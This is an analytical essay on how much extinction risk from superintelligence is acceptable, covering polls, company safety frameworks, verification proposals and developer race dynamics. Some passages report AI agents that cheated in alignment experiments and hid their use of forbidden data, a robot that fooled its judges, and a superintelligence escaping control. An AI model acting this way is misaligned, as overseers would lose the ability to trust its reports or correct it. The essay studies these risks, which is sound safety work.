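
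A forecaster who underestimated AI's mathematical ability may still have been right, or even too pessimistic, about whether people can control AI. Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction, since it could happen only once and no one would be left to check. To find evidence that would be available sooner, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and produced 75 questions about events whose outcomes would change the participants' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The answers can show whose reasoning is going wrong, though they can't confirm that a risk is 1 per cent rather than 5.

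### When is a rough estimate enough?

People often have to act on rough estimates. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and colleagues warned that it was unsafe to launch. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings about AI seriously, points out that they had no large statistical trials to support them. NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting, even without a precise probability of disaster.

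Precision matters only when it could change the decision. Suppose someone thinks launch risk lies between 5 and 40 per cent. A longtermist whose limit is 1 per cent should wait whatever the true figure is. Someone who counts only people alive today, and whose limit is 19 per cent, should launch at 5 per cent and wait at 40, and so has much more reason to want a better estimate. One reader of Hanania's article thought that 2 and 17 per cent called for much the same policy of greatly reducing the risk.

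Moderate errors in estimating the risk may also make little difference to the chance of success. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, a longtermist facing an initial launch risk of 20 per cent should wait 30 years, which gives a 96.1 per cent chance of success. A longtermist who mistakenly thought the initial risk was half as large, at 10 per cent, would launch after 23 years, when the actual risk was 2 per cent. The chance of success would then be 95.8 per cent, only 0.3 percentage points lower.

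Being wrong by a factor of ten does more damage, especially when the estimate is too low. A longtermist who thought the risk started at 2 per cent when it was really 20 would launch after seven years, and the chance of success would fall to 89 per cent, a loss of nearly seven points. Thinking the risk was 20 per cent when it was really 2 would lose only 1.4 points. A longtermist who can't choose between two estimates should therefore lean towards the higher one. On Bostrom's assumptions the same is true, though less strongly, for people who count only the living. They lose an average of 88 years of life if they mistake a risk of 50 per cent for 25, and 52 years if they make the opposite mistake.

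More information is worth a delay when it is likely enough to change the decision and the change would matter enough. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that launch risk is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that researchers have missed something and it is 60 per cent. Researchers could investigate to find out which, and if the risk is 60 per cent, twenty more years of work would cut it to 10 per cent. Launching without investigating would have a 93.1 per cent chance of success. A longtermist should be willing to wait up to about 50 years for the answer. Someone who counts only people alive today should wait no longer than about eight months, if those people die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

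Few investigations would be so conclusive. In one scenario of Bostrom's model of safety tests, for example, testing lowered the average launch risk by only two percentage points. An investigation is also worthless if the people in charge would launch regardless of what it found.

### What if several developers can each launch?

A single cautious decision-maker could allow for a rough estimate by demanding a margin of safety. When several developers can launch independently, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is

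1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one launches by mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. To bring that down to 20 per cent, each developer's chance of error would have to fall to 4.4 per cent.

The curse can arise without greed or recklessness. In 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm and provide a touch of home. A similar problem occurs at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

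Experienced bidders allow for this by offering less than they think the prize is worth, and developers could be similarly cautious. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse mainly affects people who ignore it. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each of five developers judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. A developer who judges it safe without knowing the others' views should put the chance that it is safe at 80 per cent. But if the other four have judged it dangerous, the chance is only 1.5 per cent.

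That reasoning works only if developers can learn what their rivals think. A rival that hasn't launched may think the system is dangerous, or it may not have finished its own. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also suggest sharing evidence or letting the group decide. If the five developers took a majority vote, they would wrongly approve a dangerous system less than 6 per cent of the time. But if all five relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken launch would be 20 per cent with or without a vote.

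Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group might have made history worse, since much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of those with access would presumably have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this record as a reason to welcome independent action. The argument is fair for leaks and scientific ideas, where society can usually survive a mistake and correct it, but much weaker for superintelligence, because society might not survive the first mistake.

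The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project. If launching a safe superintelligence needed the consent of five governments, and each had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one refused would be 67 per cent. A majority vote would wrongly reject it less than 6 per cent of the time.

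## What odds do governments, companies and the public accept?

A vote among governments or developers can correct mistakes about how dangerous a system is, but the voters must still decide how much danger to accept. Polls suggest that most citizens want evidence of safety first, contrary to some people's expectation that ministers, executives and citizens will all accept moderate odds because they think about the next few years rather than the distant future. The conduct of AI companies fits that expectation better.

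### What do people tell pollsters?

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults shortly before it released the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of respondents would never develop it and 34 per cent would do so only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

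The institute was campaigning for a ban, so the wording of its poll matters. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, includes the description that respondents read. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". It also said that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or weeks, which may have made respondents more cautious. But Quinnipiac University (2026), which was not campaigning for a ban, also found more concern than excitement about AI in a national poll that March.

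The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an even larger majority. In June 2026, 82 per cent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 per cent disagreed. Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers. Respondents were only asked whether they agreed or disagreed, though, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible.

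The same voters' support for a temporary ban depended on which alternative the institute offered. The ban would apply to systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is close to the near-certainty standard. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21 per cent. Under those standards, companies could go on developing AI if they guarded against extreme risks such as bioweapons and loss of control.

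At least 48 per cent of the voters must therefore have agreed that smarter-than-human AI should wait until it has been shown to be controllable, and also preferred standards to a ban. These answers are compatible, since an AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Many voters apparently want development to continue under supervision, and would ask for proof only before smarter-than-human AI is built.

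None of these questions states a probability. A voter who asks for proof may have certainty in mind, while an engineer might offer 99 per cent. Surveys that do use probabilities often ask about something other than acceptable risk. For example, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, a 2024 study, asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent, and then whether society should speed up, maintain, slow down or pause AI progress. Someone who answers "5 per cent" and "slow down" might accept a risk of 1 per cent, or might refuse even a risk of 0.01 per cent.

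### What if the question includes the odds?

The psychologist Michael Noetel and colleagues at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians about specific levels of risk. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80 per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. A majority supported even 50-year delays.

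The ten-year delay is a good test of the models in earlier sections. It implies that research removes about 21 per cent of the remaining risk each year. At that rate, under Bostrom's timing model, people who count only their own remaining years should launch at any risk below about 9.5 per cent, which means launching at once. A longtermist facing a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year should wait until the risk is just under 0.5 per cent. That takes about ten years, almost exactly the delay that four in five Australians supported.

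They probably had other reasons for it. About 620 million people would die during those ten years at today's rate, but respondents may not have believed that AI would save any of them. Experiments also suggest that few people think like longtermists. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. To a longtermist, going from 80 to 100 per cent is far worse than going from zero to 80, because only extinction ends the future. Most participants thought the step from zero to 80 made the bigger difference. A clear majority agreed with the longtermist view only when the researchers told them that survivors would have a very long and very good future.

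Half of Noetel's respondents would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, even in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the extra 20 years alone would justify a risk of up to 33 per cent.

However, up to half of the sample would take a risk of 1 per cent or more on those terms, which is hard to reconcile with the 94 per cent who said that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. By Noetel's figures, airliners kill about 150 people a year. An annual extinction risk of about one in 53 million would kill the same number on average, and that is close to Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1 per cent risk would accept it, at least 44 per cent of respondents asked for aviation's standard and also accepted a risk thousands of times greater than that standard would allow over a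 century. People seem to set a much stricter limit when the question doesn't mention what they would get in return.

Polls in America and Australia may also be a poor guide to what humanity as a whole would accept. *What does the public think about AI*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's review of surveys, notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI. It finds that people generally support careful management of AI but have only low to moderate trust in companies, and often in governments, to manage it well.

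### The Faust parameter

Very few people have published a personal limit. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says he would accept a risk of perhaps 2 per cent, which he calls his Faust parameter, in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Half of Noetel's respondents refused a 1 per cent risk, although they were offered longer lives and a solution to climate change rather than knowledge.

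Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2 per cent limit on acceptable risk for his estimate of the danger. A decision needs both a limit and an estimate. Someone with a limit of 2 per cent should go ahead if they estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent and stop if they estimate it at 10 per cent.

When a blogger asked for an estimate, Aaronson again gave about 2 per cent, this time as the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it had a similar or perhaps higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing AI research, "with extreme caution". On these figures the two chances roughly cancel out, so humanity would gain the knowledge without lowering its overall chance of survival. If the chance of a rescue were only 1 per cent, the race would make extinction one percentage point more likely overall, which would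 still be within Aaronson's limit.

Aaronson's position is coherent, but it leaves open what anyone should do differently. The first reader to comment asked what distinguished extreme caution from regular caution. Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI that year, and friends who worried about AI had asked him how he could defend the company's existence.

### What do company leaders do with their own estimates?

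AI researchers and the heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 2 to 25 per cent, according to Noetel, but the companies are still building more capable systems. The range combines the two groups, so it isn't a reliable guide to what any one executive believes. The bottom of the range is twice the 1 per cent risk that half the Australians rejected. The top is above the 19 per cent risk at which people who count only their own lives should launch in Bostrom's worked case. It is also about 25 times the longtermist's limit, which is about 1 per cent with the same rate of safety progress.

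These estimates don't show what odds executives find acceptable, because building AI is not yet the same as launching a superintelligence. An executive might put the overall risk at 25 per cent because other companies are reckless, and still intend not to launch a superintelligence unless the risk is below 1 per cent.

Executives may also believe that their own company makes the world safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent if a careful company carries on and 26 per cent if it leaves the field to its rivals. Carrying on is then the better choice, even for someone who finds 25 per cent appalling. This is a reasonable argument, but every company can make it. If five companies each think they are the careful one, most of them are probably wrong, and together they may create a risk that none of them would have chosen.

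The reasons companies give in public are mostly about benefits and competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that highly capable AI will bring significant benefits as well as new risks, and that the company's mission is to make sure AGI benefits all of humanity. Russell thinks competition prevents any company from disarming alone, and Amodei has asked for a slower pace while Anthropic continues to compete.

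In the Bryson Gillette poll, 52 per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, compared with 39 per cent of technology workers in general. Yet slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among the AI workers, so some of them must have supported both. Their answers are weak evidence that they have settled on a level of risk, though they do suggest that AI workers like the technology.

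### What limits do the companies set?

A company could publish its limit as a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper contrasts these risk thresholds with the more popular capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous. A capability threshold might require strong safeguards on any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. That rule is easier to apply, because testers can check what a model can do, but it doesn't specify how often the safeguards may fail.

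The leading companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds and verbal standards. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of those requirements, approves of the direction of the measures against misuse but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Two safety teams could both follow the rule even if one accepted a 1 per cent chance of failure and the other insisted on 0.01 per cent.

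OpenAI's standard can also change in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One of OpenAI's conditions is that the adjustment should not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so the condition is easiest to meet when the existing risk is greatest. If every company had such a clause, a release by the least careful one could allow all the others to loosen their requirements.

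Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The first version, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections the company would need at each. The version that took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026) instead begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a roadmap for safety work and regular reports on risk. An appendix contains the company's commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) describes the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open and accountable. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

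GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. Whether the change does any good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The point about honesty seems right, since a limit that a company would drop under pressure protects nobody. But it also means accepting that one company can't hold to a strict limit by itself, which is much of what people mean when they predict that decision-makers will accept moderate odds.

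Google DeepMind's safety framework also starts from capability levels. Eleven companies have followed Anthropic in adopting similar frameworks, and GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The companies' practice of describing dangerous abilities without saying what probability of disaster is tolerable has therefore influenced the law too.

### What have governments written down?

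Governments have set no limit for superintelligence comparable to Britain's limit for nuclear plants. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks each company to explain how it decides whether to accept a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect society as a whole. Companies sort risks into tiers that they largely define themselves.

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a template for a company framework, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. The template has a section on risk tiers and leaves some parts blank for the company to fill in. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore write down nearly everything regulators ask for without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

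Definitions of catastrophic risk can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the European AI Act, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. A limit of 1 per cent would be stricter if a few hundred deaths counted as a catastrophe than if it took millions.

Experts and the public both want companies to make fewer of these decisions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on how to set such limits, and they generally agreed that several groups should set the limits together. In the Bryson Gillette poll, Americans most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. National regulators came second and the companies fourth.

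Some governments are less cautious about AI than their voters. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argues that AI-specific rules should be a last resort because bad ones could slow innovation. But 72 per cent of Australians surveyed by Noetel and colleagues said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. In America, politicians are still debating whether companies should have to submit their most capable models for review before release. Voters prefer compulsory to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent, according to the AI Policy Institute, and only 16 per cent would stop states from regulating AI.

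The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls on governments to apply a much stricter standard, although it is not binding. It requires strong public buy-in as well as scientific agreement on safety, so a superintelligence that experts considered safe enough could still fall short of the standard for lack of public support. If scientists agreed that launching it carried a 1 per cent risk, and the public judged that risk as Noetel's respondents did, about half the population would still reject it.

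The polls and laws don't show what governments would do if a company were ready to launch. A government that has never named a limit might be very strict when the danger is close, as many were with Covid-19. But by then the company would have spent a lot of money, and ministers might fear that a rival country was only months behind.

### Why is the public stricter than the people who decide?

Companies are going ahead in spite of their own leaders' estimates of the danger, so disbelief in it doesn't explain the gap, though it does explain some people's lack of concern. In 2023, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 per cent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* finds that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems were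 more important or more urgent. Only 23 per cent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9 per cent thought people would keep AI under control.

Ignorance doesn't explain the public's caution well either. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do. Among those who knew most, 79 per cent considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. People who merely described themselves as experts, or who used AI every day, were more open to unrestricted development.

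A better explanation is that most people hold a strict view but don't give it much weight. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to make people act, and warnings about existential risk had the least. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. A politician can ignore an opinion that 80 per cent of voters hold and lose few votes if hardly any of them base their vote on it. Short horizons may therefore affect what people pay attention to more than what they want, since the same public tells pollsters it would wait ten years or even fifty.

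This could change. Three-quarters of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute survey expect AI to become a more important political issue.

Concern for people who are alive now could also lead decision-makers to accept more risk, for the reasons that Bostrom gives. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58 per cent thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. But opinions vary with age in the opposite way from Bostrom's model, in which people with the least time left should be the keenest to launch. Among American voters, 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. Older people may not expect AI to lengthen their lives, or may care more about their grandchildren than about themselves.

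Self-interest and competition fit the companies' behaviour better. Founders and investors would receive an unusually large share of the gains from success, while the danger would fall on everyone. Any company that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals, a problem that OpenAI acknowledges in its clause about rivals and Anthropic in its appendix. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because a company that wanted to go ahead for the money would also point to its rivals. One test would be whether companies supported binding rules that slowed all of them equally, since a company that only feared its rivals should welcome such rules.

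Governments give weight to fewer people's interests than longtermists do, and fewer than Bostrom's model includes. Bostrom told a critic of his paper that governments care relatively little even about people now living in other countries. The critic accepted this but considered it a separate moral issue, and argued that governments neglect future people mainly because they can't predict the distant future.

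If everyone in the world shared equally in the benefits of success, the acceptable risk would be the same whether a government counted only its own citizens or all of humanity, because its citizens would die in a catastrophe too. If one country keeps the benefits, the acceptable risk is higher for its citizens than for humanity as a whole. Suppose a country with 4 per cent of the world's population could make its citizens' future twice as good by launching, while everyone else's stayed the same. By the crude test for launching, the break-even risk would be 50 per cent for that country's citizens and just under 4 per cent for humanity.

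## How does the chosen standard change the way alignment is pursued?

A developer who would launch at a 20 per cent risk can keep fixing the faults of today's AI systems until few enough remain. One who will accept only a 1 per cent risk needs stronger evidence than testing can supply, and perhaps a long pause to gather it. The two developers also need different strategies when a less careful rival is about to launch.

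### What do the last ten points cost?

If a successful launch is worth 100 and a failed one nothing, raising the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent adds 10 in expected value, and so does raising it from 89 to 99 per cent. But if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first improvement takes about two years and the second nearly 23. A longtermist would wait in both cases, since a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year reduces the chance of success by only about 2 per cent over 23 years. Someone who counts only people alive today would not wait so long for the last ten points, because at Bostrom's mortality rate more than two-fifths of those people would die first.

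Some alignment researchers advise maximising the log odds of success, which reflect how hard it is to gain the last few percentage points. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Increasing the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, while increasing it from 89 to 99 per cent raises them from about 8 to 99. On a logarithmic scale, the second increase in the odds is about six times as large as the first.

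For a single choice with known probabilities, the advice to maximise the log odds of success changes nothing, because whatever raises the log odds also raises the probability. It is more useful for planning research when nobody knows the current odds. A method that doubles the odds would raise the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, from 50 to 67 per cent, or from 98 to 99 per cent. The technical achievement may be similar in each case, but the gain in expected value is far larger when the odds are near even, so log odds measure technical progress better than they measure its value.

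A regulator with a fixed risk limit of 1 per cent would judge the same improvements differently, because raising the chance of safety from 89 to 99 per cent would permit a launch, while raising it from 50 to 60 per cent would not.

### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade, largely by understanding bridges better. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues for a similar change in AI. It points out that OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

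The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the AI against both and produces an inspectable proof that it is safe, or at least an upper limit on the probability of harm. For example, an AI might decide which DNA sequences a laboratory may manufacture. Its world model would cover how molecular structure relates to disease, its specification would cap the risk of harmful use, and the verifier would check that each approved sequence stayed under the cap.

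The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can check what it does. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, describing the world may be easier than understanding how a very capable AI makes its decisions.

Specifications are hard to write for an AI that can do almost anything. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice to change jobs does harm depends on many facts about the person and the employer. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People are also hard to model. The paper suggests allowing for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting it exactly, though a range wide enough to be safe might leave very little that anyone could prove.

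These difficulties lead to the theory of agency, which studies what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, observes that people still don't know how agents who maximise expected utility should bargain, or what their initial beliefs should be, decades after theorists proposed these ideas. Anyone who insists on near-certainty has a strong reason to support this work, because a proof that an AI won't pursue the wrong goal must define what pursuing a goal means.

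Even a perfect proof is only as reliable as its world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A 1 in 10,000 chance of error each day allows a 99 per cent guarantee of no error for 100 days, but only a 69 per cent guarantee for ten years. A 99 per cent guarantee for ten years would need a daily chance of error below about 1 in 360,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over. This would work for a power grid, but a superintelligence that had escaped control might not let anyone switch to the backup.

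Soares doubts that such proofs are attainable. He adds that, contrary to what people think, they were never central to the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Yudkowsky work. His doubt is convincing for a complete proof that a superintelligence will treat humanity well, but it applies less to narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a piece of security software has no flaws of a certain kind.

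British government funding has moved towards those narrower uses. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

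Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the proving. As it does, the risk of error shifts to the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check. Faster proofs therefore help achieve near-certainty only if people can also state correctly what they want proved.

### Can today's methods get there by trial?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that humanity could avoid an AI takeover without a major breakthrough. He called this "success without dignity", and thought it had a better than 10 per cent chance even if the field of AI safety stopped growing. Developers might train some AIs to look for danger in others, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and learn to detect dishonesty from a model's internal workings. Karnofsky noted that most successful human projects look chaotic from close up, and thought these methods could work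 despite their gaps, just as a mosquito net with holes may still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky was partly hopeful because the leading models of the time learned mostly by predicting text, with little training to achieve results by whatever means worked. He feared that this would change, and it has. But his practical conclusion doesn't depend on that hope. If success is possible but not assured, many modest improvements are worth making, including better monitoring, security and communication with regulators. People who think only a miracle can help would instead focus on gaining time and finding exceptional researchers.

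In 2026 AI systems began to do some of this trial-and-error work themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people might have to supervise AIs cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

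One of two methods the agents found also worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right.

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat the best from 28 experienced researchers,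 who had up to eight hours each but couldn't try out their ideas and revise them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up the kind of safety work researchers can score automatically, but much weaker evidence about launch risk. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a more modest title, warns that the scores are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored, sometimes by hiding that they had used forbidden data.

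The hardest parts of alignment have no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even without trying to deceive anyone. Training would remove the mistakes that human reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. The AIs might also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, use arguments too difficult for people to follow, and share blind spots because they are copies of one system. A developer aiming for moderate odds might accept such an assessment after careful checks, but it would be poor support for a claim that launch risk is below 1 per cent.

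### Could each AI align the next?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, proposes handing alignment over to AIs in small steps, so that no AI has to align something vastly cleverer than itself. Developers would first train AIs that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert a year. They would then ask those AIs to build a successor that people could trust with two-year projects, and so on. The weaker AIs could check a stronger one by splitting its work into smaller parts, or by asking it to forecast past events whose outcomes they knew and it did not.

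One reader objected that the first step assumes most of the solution. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but instead learned to make its human judges think it was holding one. An AI rewarded for convincing alignment research might similarly learn to convince people without solving the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that an AI no cleverer than people would fail as they have. The essay answers that thousands of merely competent AI researchers might succeed together, and that an AI trained to follow instructions on year-long projects should usually follow them on similar ones.

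The chosen standard determines how reliable each handover has to be. If there are twenty handovers with independent risks, each can carry a risk of about 1.1 per cent when the total allowed is 20 per cent, but only 0.05 per cent when the total is 1 per cent. The early steps could be less reliable if later AIs could find and repair their predecessors' mistakes, but a hidden fault could also pass from one generation to the next.

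Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, asks only that people leave the next generation of AI in at least as good a position as their own when they built it (Bergal 2019). He does not require every future intelligence to be aligned, which makes the problem more manageable. But if each generation faced the same 10 per cent risk from its successors, the chance of getting through ten generations would be only 35 per cent.

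### Who has to show that an AI won't mislead people?

Years before ChatGPT, Christiano and Dai argued online about a danger that ordinary safety tests would miss. An AI might lead its users to false conclusions about what is worth valuing, through its own advice or by letting through persuasive messages from other AIs. Philosophers cannot check a theory of what makes life good the way someone can check a sum. Dai expected that understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to build it into an AI would take many decades.

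Christiano hoped to find a recipe that would turn the ingredients of a powerful AI into a "benign" AI that was about as capable, with little extra work. Dai asked how Christiano could ever show that such an AI would not lead people into philosophical error, or whether he planned to treat an AI as benign until somebody showed that it did.

Christiano replied that by a malign AI he meant only one that actively works towards something bad. A window is benign, he said, even though it won't protect people from sights that drive them mad. By this definition, an AI that tries to help people deliberate in the way they prefer is also benign, although their deliberation may still go wrong. Ideally the AI would keep them safe and let them put off difficult questions until they were ready.

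This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it doesn't remove the danger that Dai described. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI is malign and, if it is benign, a 10 per cent chance that it still leads humanity into a permanent and disastrous mistake. The total risk is 14.5 per cent. A developer who made certain that the AI was benign would still face a 10 per cent risk, so someone who demands near-certainty about humanity's future would have to work on both problems.

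Christiano also argued that hard philosophical questions could at most halve the value of his work. He thought that if humanity survived the arrival of AI without having learned to cooperate, it would have at least an even chance of learning before the next great danger. Solving alignment would then keep at least half the value it would have had with no such danger ahead. Dai thought even odds were much too optimistic. Most AIs would want to prevent a weapon that could destroy everyone, Dai argued, but if aligned AIs waited for people to finish thinking, unaligned ones might welcome the delay and use it to get ahead.

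Another participant suggested building only the least powerful AI that could make the world stable, then using the time gained to decide what to do with the future. Under that plan, people would accept moderate odds on a limited system so that they could be more careful about the permanent decisions. The plan works only if the limited system can keep others from launching something worse.

### Should a careful developer launch first?

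Suppose a careful developer can launch a superintelligence with a 5 per cent risk of human extinction, and a rival will soon launch one with a 20 per cent risk. If the first successful superintelligence would prevent any later dangerous launch, humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if the careful developer launches first and an 80 per cent chance if the rival does. Even someone who thinks a 5 per cent risk is outrageous seems to have a good reason to launch.

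If the careful developer's success would not stop the rival, humanity would face both risks. Its chance of survival would be 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent, which is lower than if the careful developer had never launched. Before relying on the argument, the developer would need to explain how its AI would stop a rival, perhaps in another country, without starting a war.

The rival also might not launch. If the careful developer could reduce its own risk to 1 per cent by waiting, it should wait, provided the chance that the rival launches in the meantime is below about 21 per cent. Developers are tempted to overestimate that chance.

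Each developer may also think it is the careful one. Suppose each of two companies puts its own risk at 5 per cent and the other's at 20, when both risks are really 15 per cent. The risk is the same whichever company launches first, so neither has a good reason to hurry, but both will because each thinks it is safer than the other. The unilateralist's curse adds to the problem, since the company most likely to launch early is the one that most underestimates the danger.

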